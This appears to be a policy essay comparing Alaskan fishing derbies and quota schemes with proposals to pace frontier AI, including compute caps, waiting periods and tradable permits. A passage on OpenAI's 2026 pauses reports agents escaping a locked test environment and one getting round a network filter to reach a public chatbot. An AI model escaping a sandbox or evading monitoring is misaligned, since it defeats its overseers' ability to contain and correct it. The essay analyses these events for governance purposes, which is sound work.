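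A cap on training compute can slow development considerably, even if better algorithms gradually weaken it. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Better algorithms add a further factor of 2.5 a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows about elevenfold. If a cap stopped the growth in training compute but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would double about 1.3 times a year instead of 3.5, a fall of about 60%. The fall would be smaller if progress in algorithms sped up, and developers who couldn't train bigger models would have a strong reason to put more people and experiments into algorithms.

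### Limiting the compute used for research

Larsen and Dean propose a rule that would be harder to evade. It would cap the share of each company's compute that goes to capability research, including experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with this work. In their example, a company's share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

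Developers might respond by substituting labour for compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company cut its research compute from 64 units to 15 and changed nothing else, its progress would fall to about 52% of the old rate. To make up the difference, it would need about 3.3 times as much labour. Hiring that many good researchers would be very difficult. AI agents can do much of the work, but they also run on compute, and Larsen and Dean would count their work towards the cap. Developers would therefore have less room than boat owners had to substitute other inputs for the capped one, unless their agents became more productive per unit of compute.

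Tadepalli uses the model to argue for limits of this kind. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute for experiments, and that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for this extra compute. This argument is based on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, so it is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of what caused the acceleration.

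A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute has a weakness that a cap set as a number of operations would not. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 64 of them for capability research. A 15% cap would reduce that to 15 units, but if the company expanded to 427 units, it could use 64 again. The rule would then reward whoever bought the most chips, and revenue from the compute that the company had moved to serving customers would help pay for them.

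Deciding what counts as capability research is also hard, as Larsen and Dean admit. They would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had earlier suggested a way to avoid some of these judgements. A company would have to use perhaps 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety portion. A company could still disguise capability work as safety research, but its rivals would get the results too, so this rule, unlike most input controls, reduces the reward for cheating.

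The source of the compute for safety work also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single lab that can take this compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any new capability, yet in the main version of the model it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. In Larsen and Dean's example, by contrast, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. Gan's result suggests that a regulator could reduce the risk a good deal by requiring more safety work, even without slowing anyone down. But the result depends on how quickly extra compute produces useful safety knowledge, and a 51% chance of catastrophe is still very high.

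### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, so that the world would have the option of buying time, but they did not ask for a pause. They said this effort was needed because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

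Amodei was more specific in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, but giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He proposed three steps:

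1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

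Amodei (2026), who still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

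Amodei's fourth principle is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes his reasoning in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. AI companies have used models for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently, but a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a principled line somewhere between these extremes.

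The fifth principle concerns the overall pace. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, reports that in September Amodei had suggested either limiting the compute used for capability research or blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security. He now prefers blocking models, because it rewards developers for making them safer. A capability threshold limits what developers obtain, so it isn't an input control, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a share either. Developers would race to the threshold and then race to meet the safety condition. The second race could be much more useful if regulators had a good test for safety.

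Lifland and colleagues favour something similar in the long run, a limit on risk that outside assessors would enforce, such as 1% existential risk per month. A developer that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, so where the limit was set would matter as much as having one.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve later ones. It also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security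 work.

According to The Straits Times, the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 is a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour would not solve the problem. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sympathetic to pacing than to a pause, since developers might be in a worse position when they resume after a pause. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice.

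### How much time a wait would buy

A 60-day wait does not delay the next model by 60 days, because the developer can go on working with its previous model. Suppose that the next model takes 100 units of research. With the old model's help a company completes one unit a day, and with the new model's help it completes two. Without a wait, the work takes 50 days. With a 14-day wait, the company completes 14 units in the first 14 days and the other 86 in 43 days, which makes 57 days in all. With a 60-day wait, it needs 80 days. The company therefore loses only 7 or 30 days. If a is the speed of research with the old model, b the speed with the new one, and w the length of the wait, then:

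days lost per generation = w·(1 − a/b)

This holds as long as the wait ends before the company finishes the next model. A 60-day wait sets the company back 10 days if each model is only 20% more useful than the last, and 54 days if each is ten times as useful. A wait therefore sets a company back most when AI is speeding up its own development most, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

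The losses add up over several generations. Lifland estimated the total delay with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
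|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of results are consistent, but they aren't independent, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. They also assume that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording.

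Even on these terms, a wait of 60 to 90 days would provide much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland and colleagues had suggested that companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research compute about as good as such a delay, or slightly better, and would ideally have both. The cap would slow research immediately, while the delay would matter more later.

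### Where the hurry goes

In fishing, the effect of a delay depended on whether it changed what a crew gained by hurrying. Shortening the halibut season did not change that gain, but when Alaska postponed a crab opening by 48 hours, boats that were ready first had no advantage.

Unlike the crab postponement, the proposed AI wait would start for each developer when it finishes its own model. Suppose one developer finishes on 1 March and another on 31 March. With a 60-day wait, the first can use its model for research from 30 April and the second from 30 May. The first is still 30 days ahead, so both have about as much reason as before to finish training early. The wait may weaken the incentive a little, since a 30-day lead is worth less when each generation takes longer, but much of the hurry would move to the days before the wait.

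Developers could also shift some work until after a pause, by designing experiments and installing chips while they wait and then starting everything at once. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run illustrates the problem. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because research continued in the meantime. Both could be right, since a delay can make a company lose its place without slowing the technology much. The postponement had other benefits for Anthropic, including time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

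A stricter rule would also stop developers from training the next model during the wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, advises against it. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If submitting a checkpoint for testing halted training, they would submit fewer, and they would build up better methods to apply all at once when training resumed. annawang instead proposes that developers register each checkpoint with an auditor and use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, which could start at 10 days and rise to 90.

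Developers could also move work outside the rule. If the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could advance in steps too small to count. annawang proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. elifland and romeo distinguish a wait that binds only the model's maker from one that also covers outside users. If only the maker has to wait, a rival could buy access to the newly released model and use it for research in the meantime. Lifland (2026) adds in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule on unmonitored compute.

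The remaining possibility is that whoever does not wait gains the advantage. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times unilaterally and after an accident. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced the company to pause training, and quotes Altman's view that it might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

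KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the September pause as the second in three months. On 20 September, an agent in a test environment had got round a network filter and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models but kept ChatGPT and its services for other companies running. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI later said that the pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

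Both pauses resemble the Coast Guard holding an overloaded boat in port more than they resemble a postponed opening. OpenAI stopped because of a particular fault, and nothing required its rivals to stop with it. Eleven days probably cost it little. If it had waited alone for 60 to 90 days after each new model, it could have lost much of a lead measured in months. (The same worry applies between countries, although Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can afford to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.)

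A regulator could copy the crab postponement more closely by setting common dates, such as the first day of each quarter, on which all developers could begin using new models for research. A developer that finished three weeks early would gain nothing over one that finished the day before, and could spend the time on testing. But a developer that expected to finish on 3 April would have to wait until July, so it would have a strong reason to cut its testing short and finish by 1 April. Crab captains faced similar pressure before an opening day.

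## Dividing and trading the right to fish or to train

A government that limits the total amount of fishing or AI training still has to decide who may do how much of it. In Alaska, the government gave away fishing rights, mostly to people who already owned boats, and let them sell the rights later. Most people who came afterwards had to buy rights from existing holders.

### Who received the first shares

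To get halibut shares, a person or company had to have owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish between 1988 and 1990. The size of the share depended on landings in the best five of the seven years from 1984 to 1990, according to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council. Dropping the two worst years helped owners who had missed a season. A deckhand who had worked all seven years but never owned or leased a boat received no shares.

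Past catches also divided the fleet by region. Boat owners based in Seattle favoured limits on entry. The Alaskan fleet largely opposed them, because the Seattle boats had caught more and would probably receive much of the quota.

The Council wanted to keep small boats in the fishery, so it restricted who could buy and use the shares. It sorted halibut shares into four classes: one for boats that process fish at sea, and three for other boats by length (up to 35 feet, 35 to 60 feet, and over 60). At first owners could not move shares between the length classes. Anyone whose shares came to less than 20,000 pounds received them as a block that could only be sold whole, and nobody could collect more than two blocks in one area. Buyers of shares for ordinary catcher boats generally needed 150 days' experience as crew. One boat could land at most 0.5% of the year's halibut, so the fleet could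 not shrink much below 200 boats. The Council also limited how much one person could own, but owners who started above the limits could keep what they had.

The 2005 crab programme divided the catch among more groups. The federal rule that created it, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2005), gave each licensed owner a share equal to the boat's average portion of the catch over a set period. Captains and crew received 3% of the shares, which they could use only while on board. Non-profit groups representing coastal communities in western Alaska received 10% of the catch limit, up from 7.5%.

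Processing companies got quotas too. Ordinary catcher boats had to deliver 90% of their crab to plants that held unused processor quota. They could sell the other 10% to anyone, a rule meant to give them some bargaining power over the price. Suppose the catch limit is a million pounds. The community groups receive 100,000 pounds, and crew receive 27,000 of the remaining 900,000. If owners of catcher boats hold all the rest, they must deliver about 786,000 pounds to plants with quota and can sell about 87,000 to anyone.

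### Fishing to earn a bigger share

A rough calculation shows how it could pay halibut owners to fish at a loss in the 1980s to build up a catch record. Suppose the allocation counts N years of landings and the total catch stays the same from year to year. A pound landed in one of those years then earns about 1/N pounds of quota every year from then on. If a pound of quota is worth m dollars a year to its owner, who discounts the future at a rate r, then:

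value of landing one extra pound = m/(N·r)

With m at $1, N at five years and r at 5%, the extra pound is worth $4 in future quota. An owner who thought quotas had only an even chance of arriving would still accept a loss of up to $2 a pound. (The true figure for halibut would be somewhat lower, because the quotas did not start until 1995.)

By the time the Council voted for quotas in December 1991, the years that counted toward quota shares were already over. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, use 1992–94 as their baseline because they think fewer boats were probably fishing to build a catch record by then. But discussion of limiting entry had begun in the late 1970s, so owners had plenty of warning.

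The crab rules gave crew a similar incentive. To receive shares, they generally had to have landed crab in two of the three most recent seasons and in three of the qualifying years. This requirement excluded people who had left the fishery, but it also gave anyone who expected it a reason to stay in a dangerous derby.

AI developers would face the same temptation if they expected the government to hand out compute permits in proportion to past use. Each would have a reason to buy chips and start large training runs sooner, so talk of a future limit could speed up the race. To discourage this, the government could count only compute that developers used before anyone proposed the scheme. But training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a two-year-old baseline would reflect an industry roughly a twentieth of its present size, and newer companies would get few or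 no permits.

### Fewer boats and fewer jobs

Both programmes shrank their fleets. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* gives figures for the first 15 years in those fisheries, and the crab figures are Lincoln and Woodley's:

| | At the start | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of halibut shares | 4,829 | 2,772 (2010) | Down 43% |
| Halibut boats | 2,057 | 1,090 (2010) | Down 47% |
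| Holders of sablefish shares | 1,055 | 834 (2010) | Down 21% |
| Sablefish boats | 616 | 363 (2010) | Down 41% |
| Red king crab boats | 251 (last derby) | 89 (first quota season) | Down 65% |

The fall in the number of halibut boats looks larger if the count begins before quotas. Szymkowiak and colleagues estimate that the number fell 73% between the last three derby years and 2014. The Council had wanted a smaller fleet but never said how small. Its rules on boat length seem to have preserved the mix of boat sizes. Boats under 35 feet made up 38% of the halibut fleet before quotas and an average of 35% afterwards.

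Crew lost several thousand jobs in the halibut and sablefish fisheries, although many of those jobs had lasted only a few days a year. In one season, 162 boats left the king crab fishery. If each had carried six people, as the Destination did, nearly a thousand jobs were lost. The remaining crews worked much longer seasons, so the fleet's total fishing time rose from about 750 to about 1,450 boat-days.

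The Environmental Defense Fund, which supports catch shares, reports that the total hours crab crews spent fishing stayed about the same and pay per season rose substantially. The evidence on pay is much weaker for halibut and sablefish because nobody had kept records of it. Szymkowiak and her co-authors relied on a workshop with 18 people from the industry. Participants said that crew had lost bargaining power and received a smaller percentage of the boat's revenue, but that their earnings over a season had generally risen and become more predictable.

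The best evidence on crab comes from *The distributional outcomes of rights-based management in fisheries* (Abbott, Leonard and Garber-Yonts, PNAS, 2022). The paper found that captains, crew and boat owners received a smaller share of the proceeds after 2005, because some of the money went to quota owners. Average daily pay fell slightly but still exceeded pay in other industries by about as much as before. Pay also became more equal and varied less from season to season. When leasing quota became more expensive, boat owners rather than crew bore most of the cost.

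These results seem to contradict the usual criticism. Berman (2024), in *Long-term effects of group rights to fisheries*, summarises earlier research as showing that individual rights create wealth but reduce employment and increase inequality in fishing communities. Both could be true. Abbott and his co-authors measured inequality among people whom the fishery still paid for working or for the use of a boat. A deckhand who lost his place would probably drop out of such a measure, and a quota owner's income would not appear in it. The study is good evidence against the claim that quotas impoverished the crews who stayed, but it says much less about the people who left or the towns they lived in. (The federal fisheries agency and the Property and Environment Research Center, which promotes property rights as a tool of conservation, paid for the research.)

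Economists have studied who gains and loses less than they have studied efficiency and the recovery of fish stocks, according to *Distributional Outcomes and Governance in Marine Fisheries* (Grainger, Nøstbakken and colleagues, 2025). The claim that quotas are efficient therefore rests on more research than any claim about their fairness.

### Paying an owner who stays ashore

The Council had wanted people who fished to own the quota. It required most new owners to be on board when a boat caught their fish, but let most of the original recipients hire a skipper instead. Hired skippers landed 13% of the halibut in 1995 and 46% by 2010. Some owners bought a token stake in a boat to qualify, so in 1999 the Council began requiring a stake of at least 20%. Others then bought a stake only for the length of a trip, so from 2014 they had to have owned it for a year. New owners also got round the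 rules by riding along as passengers while others fished.

In the few leases that report a price, the quota owner took 51% to 56% of what the catch sold for, and the hired skipper had to pay for fuel and crew out of the rest. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite evidence that high lease payments can lead skippers to make poor decisions about safety. An AI developer that had paid heavily for permits would also need to earn the money back quickly.

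The price of quota reflects what an owner can earn without fishing. In 2010 halibut sold for $4.86 a pound at the dock. An owner who kept half of that would receive $2.43 a year for each pound of quota, and a buyer who wanted a 10% return would pay about $24.30 for it. At that price, 10,000 pounds of quota would cost $243,000, not including a boat. The first owners could borrow against shares they had received free. According to the National Academies, rising start-up costs have badly damaged the old route from crew to owner.

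New entrants have nevertheless held most of the halibut shares since 2009, so the fishery did not close to outsiders. But the rate of entry dropped considerably over the 20 years, and in 2015 the average original recipient still owned 21% more than the average new entrant.

Some small communities lost their fishing rights when residents sold their shares or moved away. In 2004 the Council began allowing 42 coastal communities on the Gulf of Alaska to buy quota and lease it to residents, but they had to pay the market price. Communities in western Alaska did better because they received a portion of the catch directly. Six non-profit organisations hold these rights for 65 small, largely Indigenous communities. A resident can't sell a share that belongs to the whole group, so this arrangement protects future residents in a way individual quotas do not.

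### Permits that depend on risk

A compute permit scheme would raise many of the same questions about who owns the rights. The most developed proposal for frontier training comes from *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. It starts from the European Union's carbon market, which caps total emissions and lets companies trade the right to emit.

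Under his plan, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on compute and other signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period and issue permits for that amount, at least partly by auction. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their assessment would set a risk weight that multiplies the number of permits a run requires. A developer with poor safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Developers could buy and sell permits, and the regulator would enforce the rules with random audits and rising penalties.

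If a run uses u units of compute, the risk weight is w, and the developer already holds h permits, then:

permits to buy = w·u − h

Suppose four firms hold 25 permits each and one of them plans a run of 30 units. At a risk weight of 1.0 it needs 30 permits, so it must buy 5. At a weight of 1.5 it needs 45, so it must buy 20. (Christoph does not suggest particular weights.) If permits cost $10 million each, safeguards that lowered the weight from 1.5 to 1.0 would save the firm $150 million, and it would pay up to that much for them. In this respect the proposal improves on halibut quotas, which give their owners no such reward for running a safe boat.

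The reward depends on the price of permits, which stays high only if the cap is tight. Europe issued too many carbon permits at first, and the price crashed. Christoph reports that emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%, after regulators tightened the cap. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* reports that trading systems now cover about a quarter of the world's emissions, but that steep cuts have not followed. A compute cap would also need regular tightening, because better methods would let developers do more with the same compute.

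The weights create another difficulty because they change how much compute the cap allows. A hundred permits cover 100 units of compute if every developer has a weight of 1.0, but only 67 units at 1.5, and 200 at 0.5. Allowing more training makes sense if the developers really are safer, but if they have only learned to pass the evaluation, the cap loosens with no reduction in risk. Developers would have a strong incentive to learn how to pass, since a favourable score is worth $150 million in the example.

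Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work into runs too small to count. As under any compute cap, developers would still race to get the most from the compute they were allowed.

### Allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, would require allowances for the computing power that companies use to run models for customers, but not for training. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all AI computing would damage research. They aim to save energy and help smaller companies compete.

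They would give the allowances out free, using a benchmark for efficiency:

allowances = computing done × benchmark power per unit of computing × assistance factor

The assistance factor is normally 1, but the authorities could lower it, for example for a company that had broken the rules. Suppose the benchmark is 0.9 and two companies each do 1,000 units of computing, so both receive 900 allowances. One uses 1.0 units of power for each unit of computing, so it needs 1,000 allowances and must buy 100. The other uses 0.8, so it needs 800 and can sell 100. The efficient company gains even if it is small, which is an advantage over grandfathering.

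Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies would do less computing under their scheme. In their model, each extra operation improves performance by less than the one before. If a is the cost of an operation, b the price of the allowance for it, and k a measure of how quickly performance improves with compute, a company chooses:

(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations without the scheme, and (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with it

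With k at 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the amount falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The number of free allowances a company receives does not affect this amount. Receiving more makes the company richer, but using an allowance still costs b because the company can no longer sell it.

This proof covers a single year, and the result could be much weaker over several. Allowances depend on how much computing a company does, so doing more this year would earn it more allowances later. For a company of average efficiency and a benchmark of 0.9, each unit of power uses up one allowance now and brings in 0.9 of an allowance next year, which is worth about 0.86 of an allowance today at a 5% discount. The effective price of computing is therefore only about 14% of the market price of an allowance. The company would still gain from becoming more efficient but would have little reason to compute less.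 Halibut crews responded to the same kind of incentive when they fished to build a record, but here the qualifying years would never end.

Even if it worked perfectly, the scheme would do little to slow the development of stronger models. A company short of allowances could move chips from serving customers to training, which is nearly the opposite of what Larsen and Dean want from their cap on research compute. Companies could also save unused allowances for later years. If a training scheme copied that rule, a developer could save up for one enormous run. By contrast, owners of halibut quota can carry over no more than 10% of a year's quota.

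### Free permits or an auction

Bornstein and Bedi favour free allowances because companies might otherwise move to countries without the scheme. Christoph would spend auction revenue on audits and testing in countries that lack them. The way the government hands out permits greatly affects who gets rich, but has little effect on how much compute a fixed cap allows.

The contest among four developers for a prize of 100 gives an idea of how large. Suppose all the effort is compute, which costs 1 per unit, and the government caps it at 50. Developers bid for permits until a unit of compute and its permit together cost 1.5, so the permit itself costs 0.5:

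| | Total compute | Each developer spends on compute | Each developer pays for permits | Each developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 75 | 18.75 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Cap, permits sold at auction | 50 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Cap, permits given away | 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The cap cuts compute by a third whether the permits are auctioned or given away. An auction leaves the developers exactly as well off as they were, while free permits double their profit. Free permits might still be worth giving if they were the only way to get the companies to agree to the cap, as they arguably were in the halibut fishery. But each of the four developers would still use more compute if it could, and would have strong reason to compete harder in ways the cap doesn't cover.

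An auction would also remove the incentive to build early, because past use would earn no permits. But the permits might not stay with developers. American states that run carbon markets sell most of their permits at quarterly auctions, and *Investors are buying pollution permits on secondary market* (Mulkern, 2026) reports that investors have been buying them from other holders. Investors in compute permits would resemble the quota owners who stay ashore, but they might be useful, since a developer could buy from them instead of from its rivals.

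### Whether the leader would buy the most

Christoph expects trading to move scarce compute to its "highest-value uses". That means the uses for which companies will pay most, and in a race a company may pay to hold back a rival. Suppose the leading developer expects a profit of 100 if a rival can't train its next model, and 60 if it can. The rival expects to earn 25 from the model. The leader will pay up to 40 for the permits the rival needs, but the rival will pay at most 25. The leader therefore buys them, even if it has no use for the compute.

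Trading could spread compute more evenly if there were no prize for winning. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, companies with the same running costs end up using the same amount of compute, because each gains less from each additional unit. The outcome for AI depends on how much developers want permits to improve their products and how much they want them to win the race. A developer whose best model helps to build the next one would probably bid for both reasons, so I expect trading would favour the leader.

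A market with four participants would also be easy to manipulate. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. American merger guidelines from 2010 treated a total above 2,500 as highly concentrated, and four firms with 25 permits each would already be at 2,500. If one bought 20 permits, split equally among the other three, the total would rise to about 3,030. Even the small group of sablefish boats that process at sea reached only about 1,400. The three sellers might also refuse to sell, since each could gain more from stopping a competitor's training run than from the price of a few permits.

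A limit on holdings, like those in the fisheries, would prevent the worst of this. A firm limited to 30 permits could carry out a run of 30 units at a risk weight of 1.0, but only 20 units at 1.5. The limit would restrain both the leader and the riskiest runs. It would have to be far looser than the halibut limit of 0.5% per boat, because four firms can't use all the permits unless each may hold at least a quarter of them. Regular auctions would also help, because a firm that needed permits wouldn't have to rely entirely on its rivals for them.

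### Rules that protect the companies already there

Permits would strengthen an objection that critics already make to milder rules. They suspect the leading developers of asking for regulation to keep competitors out, a form of regulatory capture. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used that term for Amodei's November plan. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly claims that Amodei's fears of doomsday "conveniently crush his competition".

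Anthropic answers that the rules it supports fall hardest on companies at the frontier, including itself. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Slowing only the best models would also give weaker competitors time to catch up. This is a good answer for small companies but less convincing for a challenger that has almost caught up, which would become subject to the full rules just as it became a serious rival.

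The leading developers could also profit from a common slowdown without shutting anybody out, because each would spend less on racing. Their financial interest in such rules is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make the danger less real. The halibut derby was a bad way to fish, even though the quotas that replaced it made their owners a great deal of money.

The fisheries show how long a favour to the first owners can last. The exemption for hired skippers was supposed to ease the change to a new system. The Council spent much of the next two decades closing loopholes in it, and only in 2014 stopped the original owners from using hired skippers to catch quota they had bought since February 2010. Such rights also become harder to abolish over time. By law, crab quotas are a privilege that the government can revoke, but many of the current owners bought theirs at the market price,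 and revoking them would hurt those buyers instead of the people who had received quotas free and sold them. If compute permits expired every year and the government sold them at auction, fewer owners would have a large investment to defend.

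## Agreements among the competitors themselves

Competitors can sometimes divide what they are racing for without waiting for a government to do it. In 1997, while Congress had a ban on new quota programmes, four American fishing companies ended a derby by private contract. They still needed the government to set a fixed catch and to assure them that it wouldn't take them to court for dividing it.

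### Four companies and one afternoon

Pacific whiting is a soft fish that spoils quickly. Processors turn most of it into surimi, the paste in imitation crab. Before 1991 the American season lasted eight months. Then factory trawlers, which catch fish and process it on board, arrived from the overcrowded Alaskan pollock fishery, and the 1991 season lasted less than three months.

In 1996 the industry negotiated how to divide the catch between sectors, after a separate allocation to the Makah tribe. Plants on shore received 42%, motherships (which process fish that other boats catch) 24%, and factory trawlers 34%. The sectors no longer raced each other, but boats within each sector still did. Sylvia, Munro Mann and Pugmire report in *Achievements of the Pacific whiting conservation cooperative* that seasons at sea before 1998 lasted only 18 to 34 days.

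Four companies ran all ten licensed factory trawlers. American Seafoods had five, Tyson three, and Alaska Ocean and Glacier one each. They negotiated their percentages in one afternoon, based mainly on past catches, and allowed members to lease or trade quota. They put full-time observers on their ships before the law required it and hired a private firm, Sea State, to track the catch as it came in. A company that exceeded its share had to pay a fee.

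Their lawyers' letter to the government, Mundt MacGregor's *Whiting Conservation Cooperative Request For Business Review Letter* (1997), describes two further restrictions. Members could be expelled for discussing processing, marketing or sales with one another. They also promised not to expand in the mothership sector, where their spare ships would have intensified the race among the vessels already fishing there.

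The cooperative began work partway through the 1997 season. In 1998 only seven of the ten ships fished, over 83 days, and they turned 24% of the weight of their fish into surimi, up from 17.2% before the agreement. If factory trawlers had used all of their 70,400-tonne allotment in 1997 for surimi, the higher rate would have yielded about 4,800 extra tonnes.

The other two sectors fished for the same species off the same coast but kept racing, so they offer a useful comparison. When a mothership broke down for five days in 1998, it lost $500,000 in revenue. A factory trawler with a guaranteed share could have made its repairs and caught the fish later. The cooperative also reported that its accidental catch of yellowtail rockfish fell by more than 60% per tonne of whiting, but the racing sectors made large reductions too, which weakens the case for crediting the cooperative.

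### Pollock and crab

Some of the same companies wanted a similar arrangement for pollock in the Bering Sea, but their sector had no fixed list of participants or share of the catch. The companies asked Congress to set both (Kitts and Edwards, 2003, *Cooperatives in US fisheries*). The American Fisheries Act of 1998 reserved 10% of the catch for community groups in western Alaska. It gave half of the remainder to boats supplying plants on shore, 40% to the factory trawlers and the boats that supply them, and 10% to the mothership sector. It also limited which vessels could take part.

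The factory trawler companies formed the Pollock Conservation Cooperative, which had nine members in 2000 and seven by 2019. In 2019 American Seafoods held 47% of the cooperative's quota and the smallest member held less than 3%, according to the cooperative's *Joint Annual Report 2019* (2020) with the High Seas Catchers' Cooperative. That second cooperative consists of six boats that can deliver to the factory trawlers. In 2019 all six transferred their entire pollock quota to the larger ships and did not fish for pollock themselves. Together the two cooperatives caught all but 29 tonnes of their 490,143-tonne quota.

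The two cooperatives have agreed on penalties for catching too much pollock, but reported no enforcement action in 2019. The boats that supply plants on shore have their own cooperatives. The *2015 AFA Catcher Vessel Annual Report* (2016) lists penalties for a whole cooperative that exceeds its allocation, which give members a reason to watch each other.

The pollock figures below for the season and the first rise in yield come from the Environmental Defense Fund's *Pollock Conservation Cooperative* (2010).

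| | Before the cooperative | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whiting season, factory trawlers | 18–34 days | 83 days in 1998, and 82–197 days in the years to 2006 |
| Surimi from 100 tonnes of whiting | 17.2 tonnes | 24 tonnes in 1998 |
| Pollock season, factory trawlers | 74 days in 1998 | 285 days in 2009 |
| All products from 100 tonnes of pollock | 19.5 tonnes | 30 tonnes by about 2009, nearly 39 in 2019 |

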